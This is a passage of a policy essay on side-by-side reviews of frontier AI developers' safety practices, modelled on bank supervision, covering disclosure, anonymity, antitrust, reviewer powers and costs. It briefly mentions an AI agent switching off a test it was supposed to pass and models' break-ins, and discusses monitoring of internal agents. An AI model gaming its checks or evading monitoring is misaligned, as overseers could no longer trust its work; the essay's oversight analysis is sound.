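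The true figures would lie between the rows. Developers' tests are never fully unrelated, because their staff read the same research and often hire the same few outside testers. A shared test tends to get worse over time, because developers can deliberately or accidentally train their models to pass it. An AI test could be out of date within months, whereas the mortgage regulator left its model unchanged for years.

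### A minimum that leaves the method open

Reviewers can reply that a minimum standard need not tell companies how to meet it. The Federal Reserve's review of bankers' pay worked this way. Even a reporting requirement can leave the method open. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* takes as its model the international rules on bank disclosure, which standardise what banks report without prescribing how they manage their risks.

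For the five invented developers, the reviewers could drop the 80% rule and test how well each developer's checking catches faulty changes. They might plant 100 faulty changes among the agents' work, with a safeguard to stop them from taking effect, and require each developer to catch at least 90. One developer could have people read nearly everything quickly, another could study the riskiest changes closely, and a third could use an AI model to sort the changes first. The developer that reviews only 20% would pass if its selection was good enough for it to catch 90 of the planted changes.

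Planting more faults makes a developer less likely to pass by luck. With 20 faults and a pass mark of 18, a developer that catches 80% of faults in the long run would pass about one time in five. With 100 faults and a pass mark of 90, it would pass less than 1% of the time.

But the planted faults are themselves a common test, so developers could get better at catching the kinds of fault that reviewers plant and perhaps worse at catching others. The reviewers could reduce this problem by changing the faults every time and having several people invent them separately. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* similarly proposes revising its reporting forms at least once a year, with a faster process for when a new kind of risk appears.

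The same paper would give developers credit for the hours experts spend attacking a model, but less credit for hours spent on attacks that other testers have already exhausted. This would reward varied testing of a single model, but it would not by itself stop five developers from all buying the same set of attacks. Only a reviewer who compared their contracts would notice the duplication.

Some important practices have no result that anyone can test. Reviewers cannot stage a realistic theft by a hostile state, or find out in advance whether a chief executive will delay a profitable release. In these cases they have to judge the firm's arrangements instead of the results, and they will tend to favour arrangements they have seen before.

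Companies will also converge on the same methods without being told to if they know what reviewers prefer. A security chief who copies a published method can expect an easy review, while one who tries something new has to explain it and will take the blame if it fails. Reviewers could weaken that incentive by publishing several methods that met the standard, along with the faults each one missed.

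## What is disclosed, and to whom

A good practice can spread only if other developers hear about it, but a reviewer who tells them reveals something about the company it came from. The fifth premise holds only if the reviewer can protect what it learns. Disclosing nothing would fully protect that information but would change nothing, so the reviewer has to decide what to release and to whom.

### Four levels of disclosure

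Suppose staff at four developers take 30 minutes, one hour, three hours and two days to open an alert about an AI agent. The reviewer could disclose these results at any of four levels.

| Level | What the reviewer releases | Pressure on the laggard | Help in spreading practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Findings to the firm alone | It tells the slowest developer that two days is too long | Weak, unless the reviewer can compel a change | Little, because nobody learns how the fastest developer does it |
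| 2. The firm's place among unnamed peers | It adds that the other three take between 30 minutes and three hours | Stronger, because managers can't claim that everyone is slow | Some, because each developer learns what is achievable |
| 3. A public report with no names | It publishes the four times and describes how the fastest developer organises its shifts | Weak in public, because every company can imply that the laggard is another one | A lot, because developers outside the review can read it |
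| 4. A public report with names | It publishes each company's time | Strongest, because customers, staff and legislators can react | A lot at first, but companies may tell the reviewer less next time |

A reviewer can combine levels. The Federal Reserve mostly works at the first level, though since 2025 its staff have had to show banks how they compare with the group. It can also reach the fourth level, because it generally publishes formal enforcement actions, which name the bank. A bank can usually keep a weakness private by fixing it early, before it can lead to a public order. The Federal Reserve does not publish one type of agreement, made with banking groups that no longer count as well capitalised or well managed, because doing so would reveal their confidential ratings.

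### Why banks accept secrecy

Confidential supervisory information is anything a supervisor learns or concludes about a firm that the law bars both of them from publishing freely. It includes examination reports, letters to the bank and examiners' internal memos. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates America's national banks, currently requires a bank to get its approval before disclosing such material, with a few exceptions. *Bank Supervision* (OCC, 2026) summarises these rules.

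Banks can't refuse to be examined, but keeping the findings secret mostly suits them. In a proposal to relax its secrecy rules, the OCC (2026) explains that if customers learned examiners had criticised a bank's finances, they might withdraw their money and cause the failure the examiners were trying to prevent. Examiners would then hesitate to write blunt letters, and banks would be less willing to volunteer their problems.

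The fear of a run hardly applies to AI developers, which have no depositors. The argument about candour applies more strongly, because a developer in a voluntary review can withhold whatever might embarrass it. Developers would also have less legal protection than banks. A legal privilege helps bank regulators keep examination material out of lawsuits, and only the regulator can waive it. A private reviewer would have to rely on a contract, and a court could still order it to hand over its notes. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that attorney-client privilege may protect a law firm's findings, but doubts that law firms have the technical expertise for such reviews.

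The OCC now thinks its rules put too much weight on secrecy. In August 2026, it proposed letting banks share confidential material without approval in six situations, such as merger talks. Another bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, had proposed similar changes in June, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026).

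The OCC's proposal would let trade associations and nonprofits receive anonymised material and publish it in aggregate, according to Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*. Banks could then pool their letters to see whether examiners had criticised them all for the same thing, which would help settle the argument about unwritten standards.

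The OCC would also normally release records at least 25 years old on request, since most of the staff involved will have left and the criticisms will no longer apply. A reviewer of AI developers could release its records much sooner. After three years, publishing criticism of how a company tested a since-retired model would do the company little harm and would let outsiders check whether the reviewer had been too lenient.

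### The sales-practice review after Wells Fargo

In September 2016, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million because its staff had opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission, mostly to meet sales targets. Later reviews raised the estimate to as many as 3.5 million. The OCC, which had taken part in the settlement, began examining other banks that October. *Federal regulator launches broad review of banks' sales practices* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) reports that the agency wanted to know whether those banks' controls would prevent the same abuse.

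The review covered more than 40 large and medium-sized banks and three years of new accounts. American Banker's *Banks took wide-ranging actions to head off more sales abuses* puts the number of accounts at 500 million to 600 million. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported from a congressional hearing that the OCC found problems with about 20,000 accounts, fewer than half of which were potentially unauthorised. Some banks, like Wells Fargo, had also rewarded staff for opening accounts that customers never used.

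The OCC told individual banks to fix more than 250 problems. The Economist's *Other American banks may have misbehaved as Wells Fargo did. Which ones?* lists the causes the agency gave, including badly controlled sales promotions and poor technology. Banks refunded fees, closed unwanted accounts and corrected customers' credit records.

The OCC finished the review without announcing any of this. The public found out in June 2018 from American Banker's *Wells Fargo not alone*, which reported that the review had uncovered several systemic issues. Joseph Otting, who then ran the agency, told Congress that it "did not find pervasive or systemic issues". Otting and American Banker may have meant different things by "systemic", but nobody outside the agency could check.

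Otting refused to name the banks, saying examination results are private. He said 250 problems was a small number compared with the roughly 4,000 his agency was tracking at any time. Carolyn Maloney, a Democratic congresswoman, found it "deeply disturbing" that the OCC had taken no public action. Her colleague Stephen Lynch said failing to hold banks publicly accountable created a moral hazard, meaning banks would have less reason to behave well. Eight Democratic senators complained that investors and the public could not tell whether Wells Fargo's misconduct was an industry-wide problem.

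Judging by the published figures, Otting was probably right that no other bank came close to Wells Fargo, since even 10,000 unauthorised accounts out of 500 million is one in 50,000. But he could have answered the senators better without naming any bank. Those 10,000 accounts could be 250 at each of 40 banks, or 2,000 at each of five banks and none elsewhere. With so many banks in the sample, the OCC could have published how the accounts were distributed with little risk of exposing any of them. Its silence was also unfair to the well-run banks, which could not publish a good result without permission.

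In December 2025, the OCC named the nine largest national banks in its preliminary findings on "debanking", which means denying people services because of their politics, religion or lawful business (OCC, 2025). An executive order had called for the review. The OCC concluded that all nine banks had restricted some lawful industries, such as coal mining and firearms, between 2020 and 2023. It did not rank the banks, and it attributed the one policy it quoted to "at least one bank".

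Even under secrecy rules, a regulator can evidently name firms when the government wants it to. An AI developer out of favour with the government might fear that reviewers would publish its weaknesses and keep a rival's private. Reviewers could reduce that fear by deciding, before they see any results, what would lead them to name a company.

### The British way of publishing without names

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regularly runs multi-firm reviews, which examine one subject at many firms. It usually publishes its findings without naming the firms, and includes examples of good and poor practice.

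In March 2025, the FCA published a review of how 36 firms valued private assets, such as stakes in unlisted companies. These assets have no daily market price, so fund managers have to estimate their value, and a high estimate can increase the manager's fee. The FCA found good practice in how firms reported to investors and used outside valuers. It also found that firms had often overlooked conflicts of interest beyond their fees, and that many had no set process for revaluing assets after a sudden event, such as a market crash.

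The FCA named no more firms than the OCC did in 2018, but it published enough detail for others to learn from. A manager who was not in the sample could read the report in an afternoon and ask colleagues what they would do after a crash. The FCA also told firms to consider the findings, so its supervisors can later ask any of them what they changed. An investor, however, can't use the report to avoid the weaker firms.

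British law restricts what the FCA may reveal about a firm without consent. The restriction does not cover a summary from which nobody can work out information about a particular firm. This test is workable for a summary covering 36 firms but much harder to meet for one covering four.

### Anonymity among four companies

Suppose a report covers four developers and calls them A, B, C and D. Each company recognises its own results, so it has three rivals to match with three labels, which it can do in six ways. If the report mentions that Company C delayed a model in March, and only one of the rivals has publicly announced such a delay, two possible matches remain. A second fact of that kind would identify the other two rivals.

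| Firms in the report | Rivals that could be the weakest | Ways to match rivals with labels | Ways left after one public fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 5,040 | 720 |
| 36 | 35 | About 10⁴⁰ | About 3 × 10³⁸ |

The second column applies if the reader's own company is not the weakest. With 36 firms, a reader who identifies one learns almost nothing about the rest.

Companies could also combine what they know. If two of the four told each other their labels, only two ways to match the remaining labels would be left, and if a third joined them, they could identify the fourth. Engineers who have moved between developers might recognise a former employer's procedures even without labels. If reviewers publish a weakness they found at all four, they reveal that each company has it. METR offered to anonymise companies' information on request, but readers knew which four had taken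 part.

Reviewers could give each company a new anonymous label for every question. In a report on seven questions, a reader who identified a company in one answer would learn only that answer, not all seven. But readers also couldn't tell whether the same company came last every time, which is what someone looking for a laggard most wants to know.

The OCC's proposed rule would allow an anonymised story from an examination only if it did not reveal anyone's affairs "either directly or indirectly". Few stories about one of four AI developers would pass that test. Reviewers should therefore tell the companies at the outset that rivals may recognise them. A company that learned this only after publication would probably be much less open in the next review.

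### Findings that would help an attacker

Leaving out names can protect a company's reputation without protecting its model weights. If a report states that one of four developers keeps a copy of its weights on a server that any employee can reach, a spy can try all four.

Reviewers can still publish what good security looks like, as RAND did with its five security levels, and keep the weaknesses they find confidential. They can also delay publishing those weaknesses. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. A developer might need much longer to rebuild its internal network, so for the security of model weights, reviewers should probably wait until they have verified the repair.

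The reviewers' own files are another security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. The count covers outside firms in general, so it is weak evidence about reviewers. Homewood and colleagues recommend recording which files each reviewer opens, limiting each person's access, and having reviewers read the most sensitive documents in a secure room.

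A horizontal review could go further and divide the work so that no examiner sees the detailed weaknesses of more than one developer. The person who writes the comparison would receive only grades and short summaries. Examiners might then miss a shared fault, such as the one in Irregular's hacking tests. Reviewers could pool the names of suppliers, which are less sensitive, and keep the details of each company's defences separate.

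### When rivals learn each other's practices

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) limits what rivals may tell one another, because companies that know each other's plans can stop competing without signing an agreement. Developers could break the law if a safety comparison helped them coordinate prices or release dates.

In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the technology think tank ITIF judges the risk of sharing information by whether it is strategic or routine, current or historical, and company-specific or aggregated. The average time that four developers took to read alerts last spring is routine, historical and aggregated, so sharing it should be fairly safe. The number of weeks one developer will spend testing its next model is strategic, current and company-specific, so sharing it should be riskier. Unfortunately, decisions about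 release dates are also where competition most discourages caution.

ITIF wants the agencies to restore a safe harbour for health care that they created in 1996 and withdrew in 2023. The safe harbour protected surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed to each figure, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it. A review of four AI developers would not have met the five-participant minimum.

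Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes how uncertainty about antitrust law affects developers. Six of the largest belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helps its members share safety information. Its director testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect rivals that copy a model by training on its answers, and had not discussed how to stop them. In-house lawyers have had less guidance since late 2024, when the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

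Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, agrees that the fear of an investigation may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. But much of the evidence comes from the companies, and a developer that doesn't want to help its rivals has an obvious reason to blame the law. Just Security concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may play a part, and that the law presumably already allows some sharing.

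A bill before the U.S. Senate, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would make the position clearer by exempting companies that exchange information about serious AI risks, including the theft of models and the loss of human control over them. The exchange would have to be in good faith and have no other substantial purpose, and the companies would have to prove both if sued. They could not exchange prices or costs. They could agree to delay a release if they first notified the Department of Justice in writing. The Just Security article strongly supports the bill, which its writers helped to shape.

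As drafted, the exemption would probably cover a comparison of how developers monitor their agents or protect their weights. A company that used what it learned to improve its products would lose the protection, but safety improvements and product improvements could be hard to separate. Better monitoring, for instance, might also let a developer run more agents at once.

Developers can avoid much of the antitrust risk by not talking to one another directly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that direct sharing between companies could break antitrust law, and that a public or private intermediary should therefore handle it. A horizontal reviewer already fills this role. It can describe a company's good method of checking agents' work without disclosing how many agents the company runs, what they cost or when its next model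 is due.

Using an intermediary doesn't make every exchange lawful. In 2023, the Department of Justice sued Agri Stats, a company that collected data from competing meat processors and sold them detailed industry reports. The department alleged that the reports helped processors to compete less. In separate lawsuits, meat buyers claimed that processors could match unnamed entries to their rivals. A reviewer of four AI developers would have the same trouble hiding identities, so it should rely more on choosing harmless subjects and older data than on removing names.

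### A different level for each subject

How much reviewers should disclose depends on what they find, and each audience can receive a different version. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving the full report on a company to its board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and giving the public a summary or a redacted version. Homewood and colleagues suggest a similar split for reviews of a single company. A horizontal reviewer also has to decide what to tell the other developers.

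| Subject | To the developer concerned | To the other developers | To the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of outside testing | Full findings | Every company's terms, by name | The same, by name |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Full findings, sent to the board | The range of practice and the methods that worked | The methods at once; names only if a serious weakness remains at the second visit |
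| Protection of model weights | Full findings, on paper in a secure room | Defences that worked, without details of anyone's network | General lessons, after the reviewers have verified the repairs |

Naming individual developers is easiest to justify when disclosing the terms of outside testing. Publishing the number of days that testers had with a model would not help a thief, and readers need that number to judge the test results. A developer that objected that the terms were commercially sensitive would have to explain why its customers should not know that testers had, say, four days instead of 20.

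For monitoring, the table follows the Federal Reserve's practice, in which reviewers keep findings private at first but can threaten a public order. A company can be candid on the first visit because it still has time to fix what the reviewers find. For the threat to be real, the company must agree before the review starts that it cannot veto being named later. Developers that expect to do well may readily agree, but the developer that most needs the pressure has the strongest reason to refuse.

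## Who could run such reviews, and with what powers

A developer that expects a bad result can decline to join a voluntary review, which would leave the company that most needs examining out of the comparison. The fifth premise therefore depends on whether a reviewer could obtain the evidence as well as protect it.

### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer needs the right to demand the same evidence from every developer at the same time. METR got four companies to cooperate by asking them, but unanimous agreement becomes less likely as the group grows. If five developers each have a 90% chance of agreeing, and each decides independently, the chance that all five agree is only 59%. If each has an 80% chance, it falls to 33%.

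The reviewer also needs staff who can judge the evidence. For example, an examiner reading the log of an AI agent's work has to notice if the agent switched off a test it was supposed to pass. Many of the people who could spot this already work for an AI developer.

The reviewer has to be independent of both companies and politicians. A reviewer that relies on a company's money or goodwill may soften its findings, and one that answers to a politician may be harder on companies the politician dislikes.

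The penalty for refusing to hand over files has to be large enough to deter companies. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation sets its spending threshold at $100 million a year. A $1 million fine is only 1% of that, so a company might prefer to pay it and withhold its files.

### A government supervisor

Wills proposes the strongest consequence for turning examiners away. The law would forbid a company to train a model above a set amount of computing power unless it submitted to supervision, so a company that refused would have to stop training such models. Supervisors could read internal documents, observe meetings and question staff at any level without opening a formal investigation. That suits a horizontal review, because an examiner comparing how five companies log their agents' work doesn't suspect any of them of an offence.

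In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that officials should have this much discretion only when no other form of regulation could do the job, the aim is important enough to justify the risk, and supervision can achieve it. A comparison of testing contracts would probably not meet these conditions, since a narrow power to demand documents would be enough. A comparison of internal deployment has a stronger case, because reviewers would need to interview staff and ask follow-up questions.

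The fictional scenario by Americans for Responsible Innovation describes most of the staff such a review would need. Resident examiners at each company see its internal test results and the records of who raised a concern with whom. Specialists test one area of risk at every developer, so they know how the companies' models compare. If, in the same month, the resident teams also asked their companies the same questions about working practices, they would be carrying out a common-scope review.

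In the scenario, a company has seven days to answer a letter of findings. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let senior officials immediately halt a model's development or use in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

Political independence is harder to secure. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. It also describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, then lifted them after informal negotiations. A company with that experience might see an examiner's request as the start of another dispute.

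Pay is another obstacle. Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's salary. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* gives a budget of $15 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models. At Thomas's figure, the whole budget would pay for about 15 engineers. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract people for less, which may work for some.

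### An industry body under federal oversight

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Brokers must belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and can change them. Thomas proposes a similar body for AI, with compulsory membership. Its staff would audit developers' practices throughout a model's life, including for models that only the developer's employees use.

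Such a body could pay market salaries. Under Thomas's plan, a charge on companies that sell computing power would fund it, so no single developer could threaten to cut its budget. Independent governors would outnumber industry ones by two or three, and only the board could remove its members. The companies' safety officers would also form a standing committee, which could help good practice spread.

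Thomas expects members to support enforcement because each wants its rivals examined, which is plausible when one company lags behind the others. But when all of them share a weakness, industry governors have little reason to raise it. Thomas responds that the federal supervisor could demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body failed to produce an adequate one. The arrangement would still depend on an able and willing government agency, although the agency would need fewer staff.

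FINRA's record is mixed. In 2009, its own special review concluded that its examiners had missed opportunities to investigate Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud. Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary regulator the same freedom over pay and procedure, but he argues that it never has, whereas it has repeatedly given that freedom to industry bodies. His argument concerns what Congress is likely to pass and doesn't show that an industry body would supervise better.

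Google proposed a body of this kind in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own plan in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a third version, which would report to the SEC, according to Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. It was meant mainly to vet models, so it might not have compared working practices. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation. No such body appears to exist yet.

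Thomas thinks the president could start without Congress by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The government could then refuse to buy from companies that ignored the agreed standards, which would give any developer that wants federal contracts a reason to follow them.

### Private auditors and embedded evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information and assesses the company more broadly. The auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

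A reviewer comparing audits has to check that they were done at the same level, so that no company looks worse merely because its auditor saw more.

Auditors have the relevant skills, but a company usually chooses and pays its own auditor. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes passing the fees through a fund run by the regulator and limiting how much of an auditor's income could come from one developer. In the final phase of its plan, the government would assign each developer a second auditor for every area of risk. The group also believes there is no healthy market for such work today, so it wants government examiners to do it first.

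*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That body might be able to run horizontal reviews cheaply. It could require every auditor to ask its client the same ten questions in the same quarter, then compare the audit files. Its conclusions would depend on the quality of the auditors' work, which it could check by reinspecting a sample.

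Embedded evaluators already have the deepest access, but each company negotiates its own terms. The pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI don't oblige other developers to admit evaluators. Developers could create a voluntary horizontal review by all signing the same contract with the same evaluator, covering the same months and letting it compare their practices. Any of them could still refuse, and the evaluator could do little except make the refusal public.

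| Reviewer | Same evidence from all at once | Staff | Independence | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | Yes, if a law grants the power | Hard to recruit on government pay | Good from companies, weak from politicians | Potentially the right to train or deploy models |
| Industry body under federal oversight | Yes, if membership is compulsory | Could pay market salaries | Depends on the board and its federal supervisor | Fines or suspension of a model |
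| Private auditors | Only with compulsory audits and common questions | Skilled but scarce | Weak if the company chooses and pays | Little unless the law, insurers or customers require an audit |
| Embedded evaluators | Only if every company agrees | Very skilled but few | No fees in METR's case, but it needs the companies' goodwill | Bad publicity |

### What the European Commission can demand

As of December 2026, the European Commission's powers come closest to what a horizontal reviewer needs. Since 2 August, its AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. Article 91 allows the Commission to request documents and information from them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August.

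Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered security, independent outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market, and its recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

The safety questions cover subjects that a horizontal reviewer might well choose, but the Commission has not published them, so outsiders can't tell whether every developer had to answer the same ones. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, connects the requests sent to those two companies with their models' break-ins over the summer. The AI Office had apparently found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. If the Commission put its detailed questions only to companies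 that had reported incidents, it was conducting an investigation and would learn little about the rest of the industry.

Under Article 101 of the Act, a company can be fined for failing to comply with a request. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

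The European Commission titled its first requests "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, under the EU AI Act's separate rules on AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. If the same distinction applies to requests about models, the Commission would have to issue a formal decision before it could penalise a company for not answering.

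The Commission can test a model itself if a company's answers are insufficient, and Article 92 allows it to appoint independent experts for this. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments. These powers would help it compare models, but they would be less useful for finding out who reads a developer's alerts, because Article 92 covers model evaluations and does not provide for resident examiners.

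Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. It applies to companies that put models on the European market, but some of the most worrying behaviour happens in tests or during internal use. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Her view would help a reviewer examining internal deployment, but a developer could challenge it in court if the model had never been on sale in Europe.

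### American state laws

New York is creating the closest American equivalent to a supervisor. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up an office for frontier developers within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office will assess large developers and publish annual reports. The department already examines banks and insurers, so it should know how to ask several firms the same questions, but it will have to recruit people who understand AI agents.

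Developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, both small sums for a frontier developer. Nobody has yet tested how much internal evidence the office can demand beyond the filings the law requires.

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A reviewer could compare these summaries if every company used the same definitions. The law does not require outside audits or give the office a team of examiners to visit the companies.

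Illinois has a frontier AI bill, SB 315. State audit requirements may help outsiders trust a company's claims, but they don't necessarily produce comparable results. If each auditor checks a developer against that developer's own framework, every company faces a different test. A state could solve this by adding a short set of questions that all auditors must answer.

Companies may also persuade Congress to override the states. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint that would write the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law, pre-empt state rules and strengthen CAISI (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). CAISI now relies on companies to cooperate, so the plan would make horizontal reviews easier only if CAISI gained the right to demand evidence.

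### The Federal Trade Commission and the White House accord

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, is well placed to compare companies because Section 6(b) of its founding act lets it order several of them to answer the same questions, even if it suspects none of them of breaking the law. In January 2024, it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions.

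The FTC's current inquiry appears to have a different purpose. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an investigation of several leading AI companies over unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and expects the FTC to compel testimony and documents. Investigators could collect excellent evidence this way, but they would be looking for violations of the law, and a developer with weak monitoring may not have deceived anyone if it never claimed to do better. Executives who fear a lawsuit will also have their lawyers check every answer.

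The White House accord is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and ask an independent board committee to review the results.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors are due a month before the standards they are supposed to apply. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and want standards for auditing internal controls.

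Having six companies work to the same dates would help a horizontal reviewer. If their auditors asked the same questions and sent the answers to one office, the accord could produce a useful comparison in 2027. So far, nobody seems to have the job of making that comparison. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump has called it only "morally binding".

The government's new AI task force may change this. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the task force has a working group on the accord, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that it is considering compulsory incident reports. Its recommendations are due in February 2027. An executive order of June 2026 set up an earlier, voluntary scheme for developers to let the government test certain models for up to 30 days before release. Mondaq's *New Executive Order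 Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* notes that the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence.

| Power | Could it support a side-by-side review? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, on paper, if the Commission asks every developer the same questions | Doubts about internal use and about whether companies must answer simple requests |
| New York's RAISE Act | Possibly, from 2027 | Untested access and low fines |
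| California's SB 53 | Only a comparison of filings | No examiners and no common definitions |
| FTC orders under section 6(b) | Yes, on paper | The FTC has little experience of judging AI safety practice |
| Current FTC investigation | It could gather the evidence | Investigators look for violations, not good practice |
| White House accord | Only if the companies agree | No common reviewer and no penalty |

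### What it would cost

A horizontal review costs much less than permanent supervision. In a scenario by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a fictional developer is the twelfth company under the law, and each company has a resident team of 10 to 12 people. The government would therefore need 120 to 144 resident examiners. At $1 million each, they would cost eight to ten times CAISI's whole budget. The Federal Reserve's resident teams had a similar total size in 2014, when it assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest banks.

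If eight specialists reviewed one practice at five developers, they might spend ten weeks preparing, two weeks at each company and eight weeks writing, or 28 weeks in all. That is 224 weeks of work, a little over four years for one person, and would cost about $4.3 million at the same pay. Travel, secure equipment and lawyers would add to that, but a single review would still cost a small fraction of what resident teams would. The reviewers would know less about each company than a resident team, so they would depend more on its cooperation in finding the right records.

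The financial cost would hardly matter to the developers, as Thomas argues about the cost of joining his proposed body. Staff time is a more serious burden. If a review occupies 20 people for two weeks, those people would probably include the engineers who run the monitoring and would have to fix it. A developer could also face questions from the FTC, regulators in Brussels and New York, its auditor and its embedded evaluators in the same quarter.

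Reviewers could reduce the burden on developers by agreeing on one set of records that each developer prepares once. Sharing those records would be difficult, though, because reviewers work under different secrecy rules and a company may not want the FTC to see what it told an evaluator in confidence.

### Yearly reviews and monthly models

Leading developers now release models every few weeks. A company that released one every six weeks would release at least four during a 28-week review, so findings about a particular model would soon be out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it once an assumption no longer holds. For example, a horizontal reviewer could record that a company's result on alerts remains valid until the company replaces its monitoring system.

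More frequent testing would quickly use up the available staff. In the scenario by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the government has 30 days to test each new frontier model before the company uses it internally. If 12 developers each prepared a model every six weeks, the government would have to run 104 tests a year for each area of risk, with eight or nine under way at any time. Not every update would need a full test, but the group expects that the government probably couldn't keep examining every developer continuously.

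Its proposed quarterly reports on automated research offer a less demanding way to follow changes between reviews, and developers would also have to report any major change within four business days. If companies used common definitions, a reviewer could see, for example, that the share of agents' work that people check had fallen from 60% to 20% at one company but not at the others. The reviewer could then visit that company before the next yearly review.

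### Developers in other countries

An American reviewer has no right to enter a Chinese developer's offices. This leaves a serious gap. Eastland and Cook report that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, rivals more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. A review of American companies alone could identify the one with the weakest safety practices and still miss a foreign developer whose practices are worse.

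Governments have some influence over foreign developers because they can control access to customers. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the European Commission also sent its requests to Chinese companies. Thomas would bar American cloud providers from offering a foreign model unless the industry body had certified that the version sold in the United States met the body's rules. He expects that business customers would mostly comply, but that a determined individual could still get around the restrictions.

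Neither approach works well against a company that publishes its model weights and doesn't need foreign customers. Thomas suggests a public register of open-weight models that pass safety tests, but a register would leave the developer's internal practices unexamined.

Google has proposed that each country test its own companies' models and recognise the others' approvals. Reviews of working practices would also require supervisors to agree on common questions. Seven agencies from five countries did this for banks in 2007, when they had legal powers over the firms and faced a crisis that threatened them all. American, British and European officials could plausibly do the same for AI developers. Without China's participation, reviewers would have to assess Chinese developers mainly from their published documents and the behaviour of their released models.
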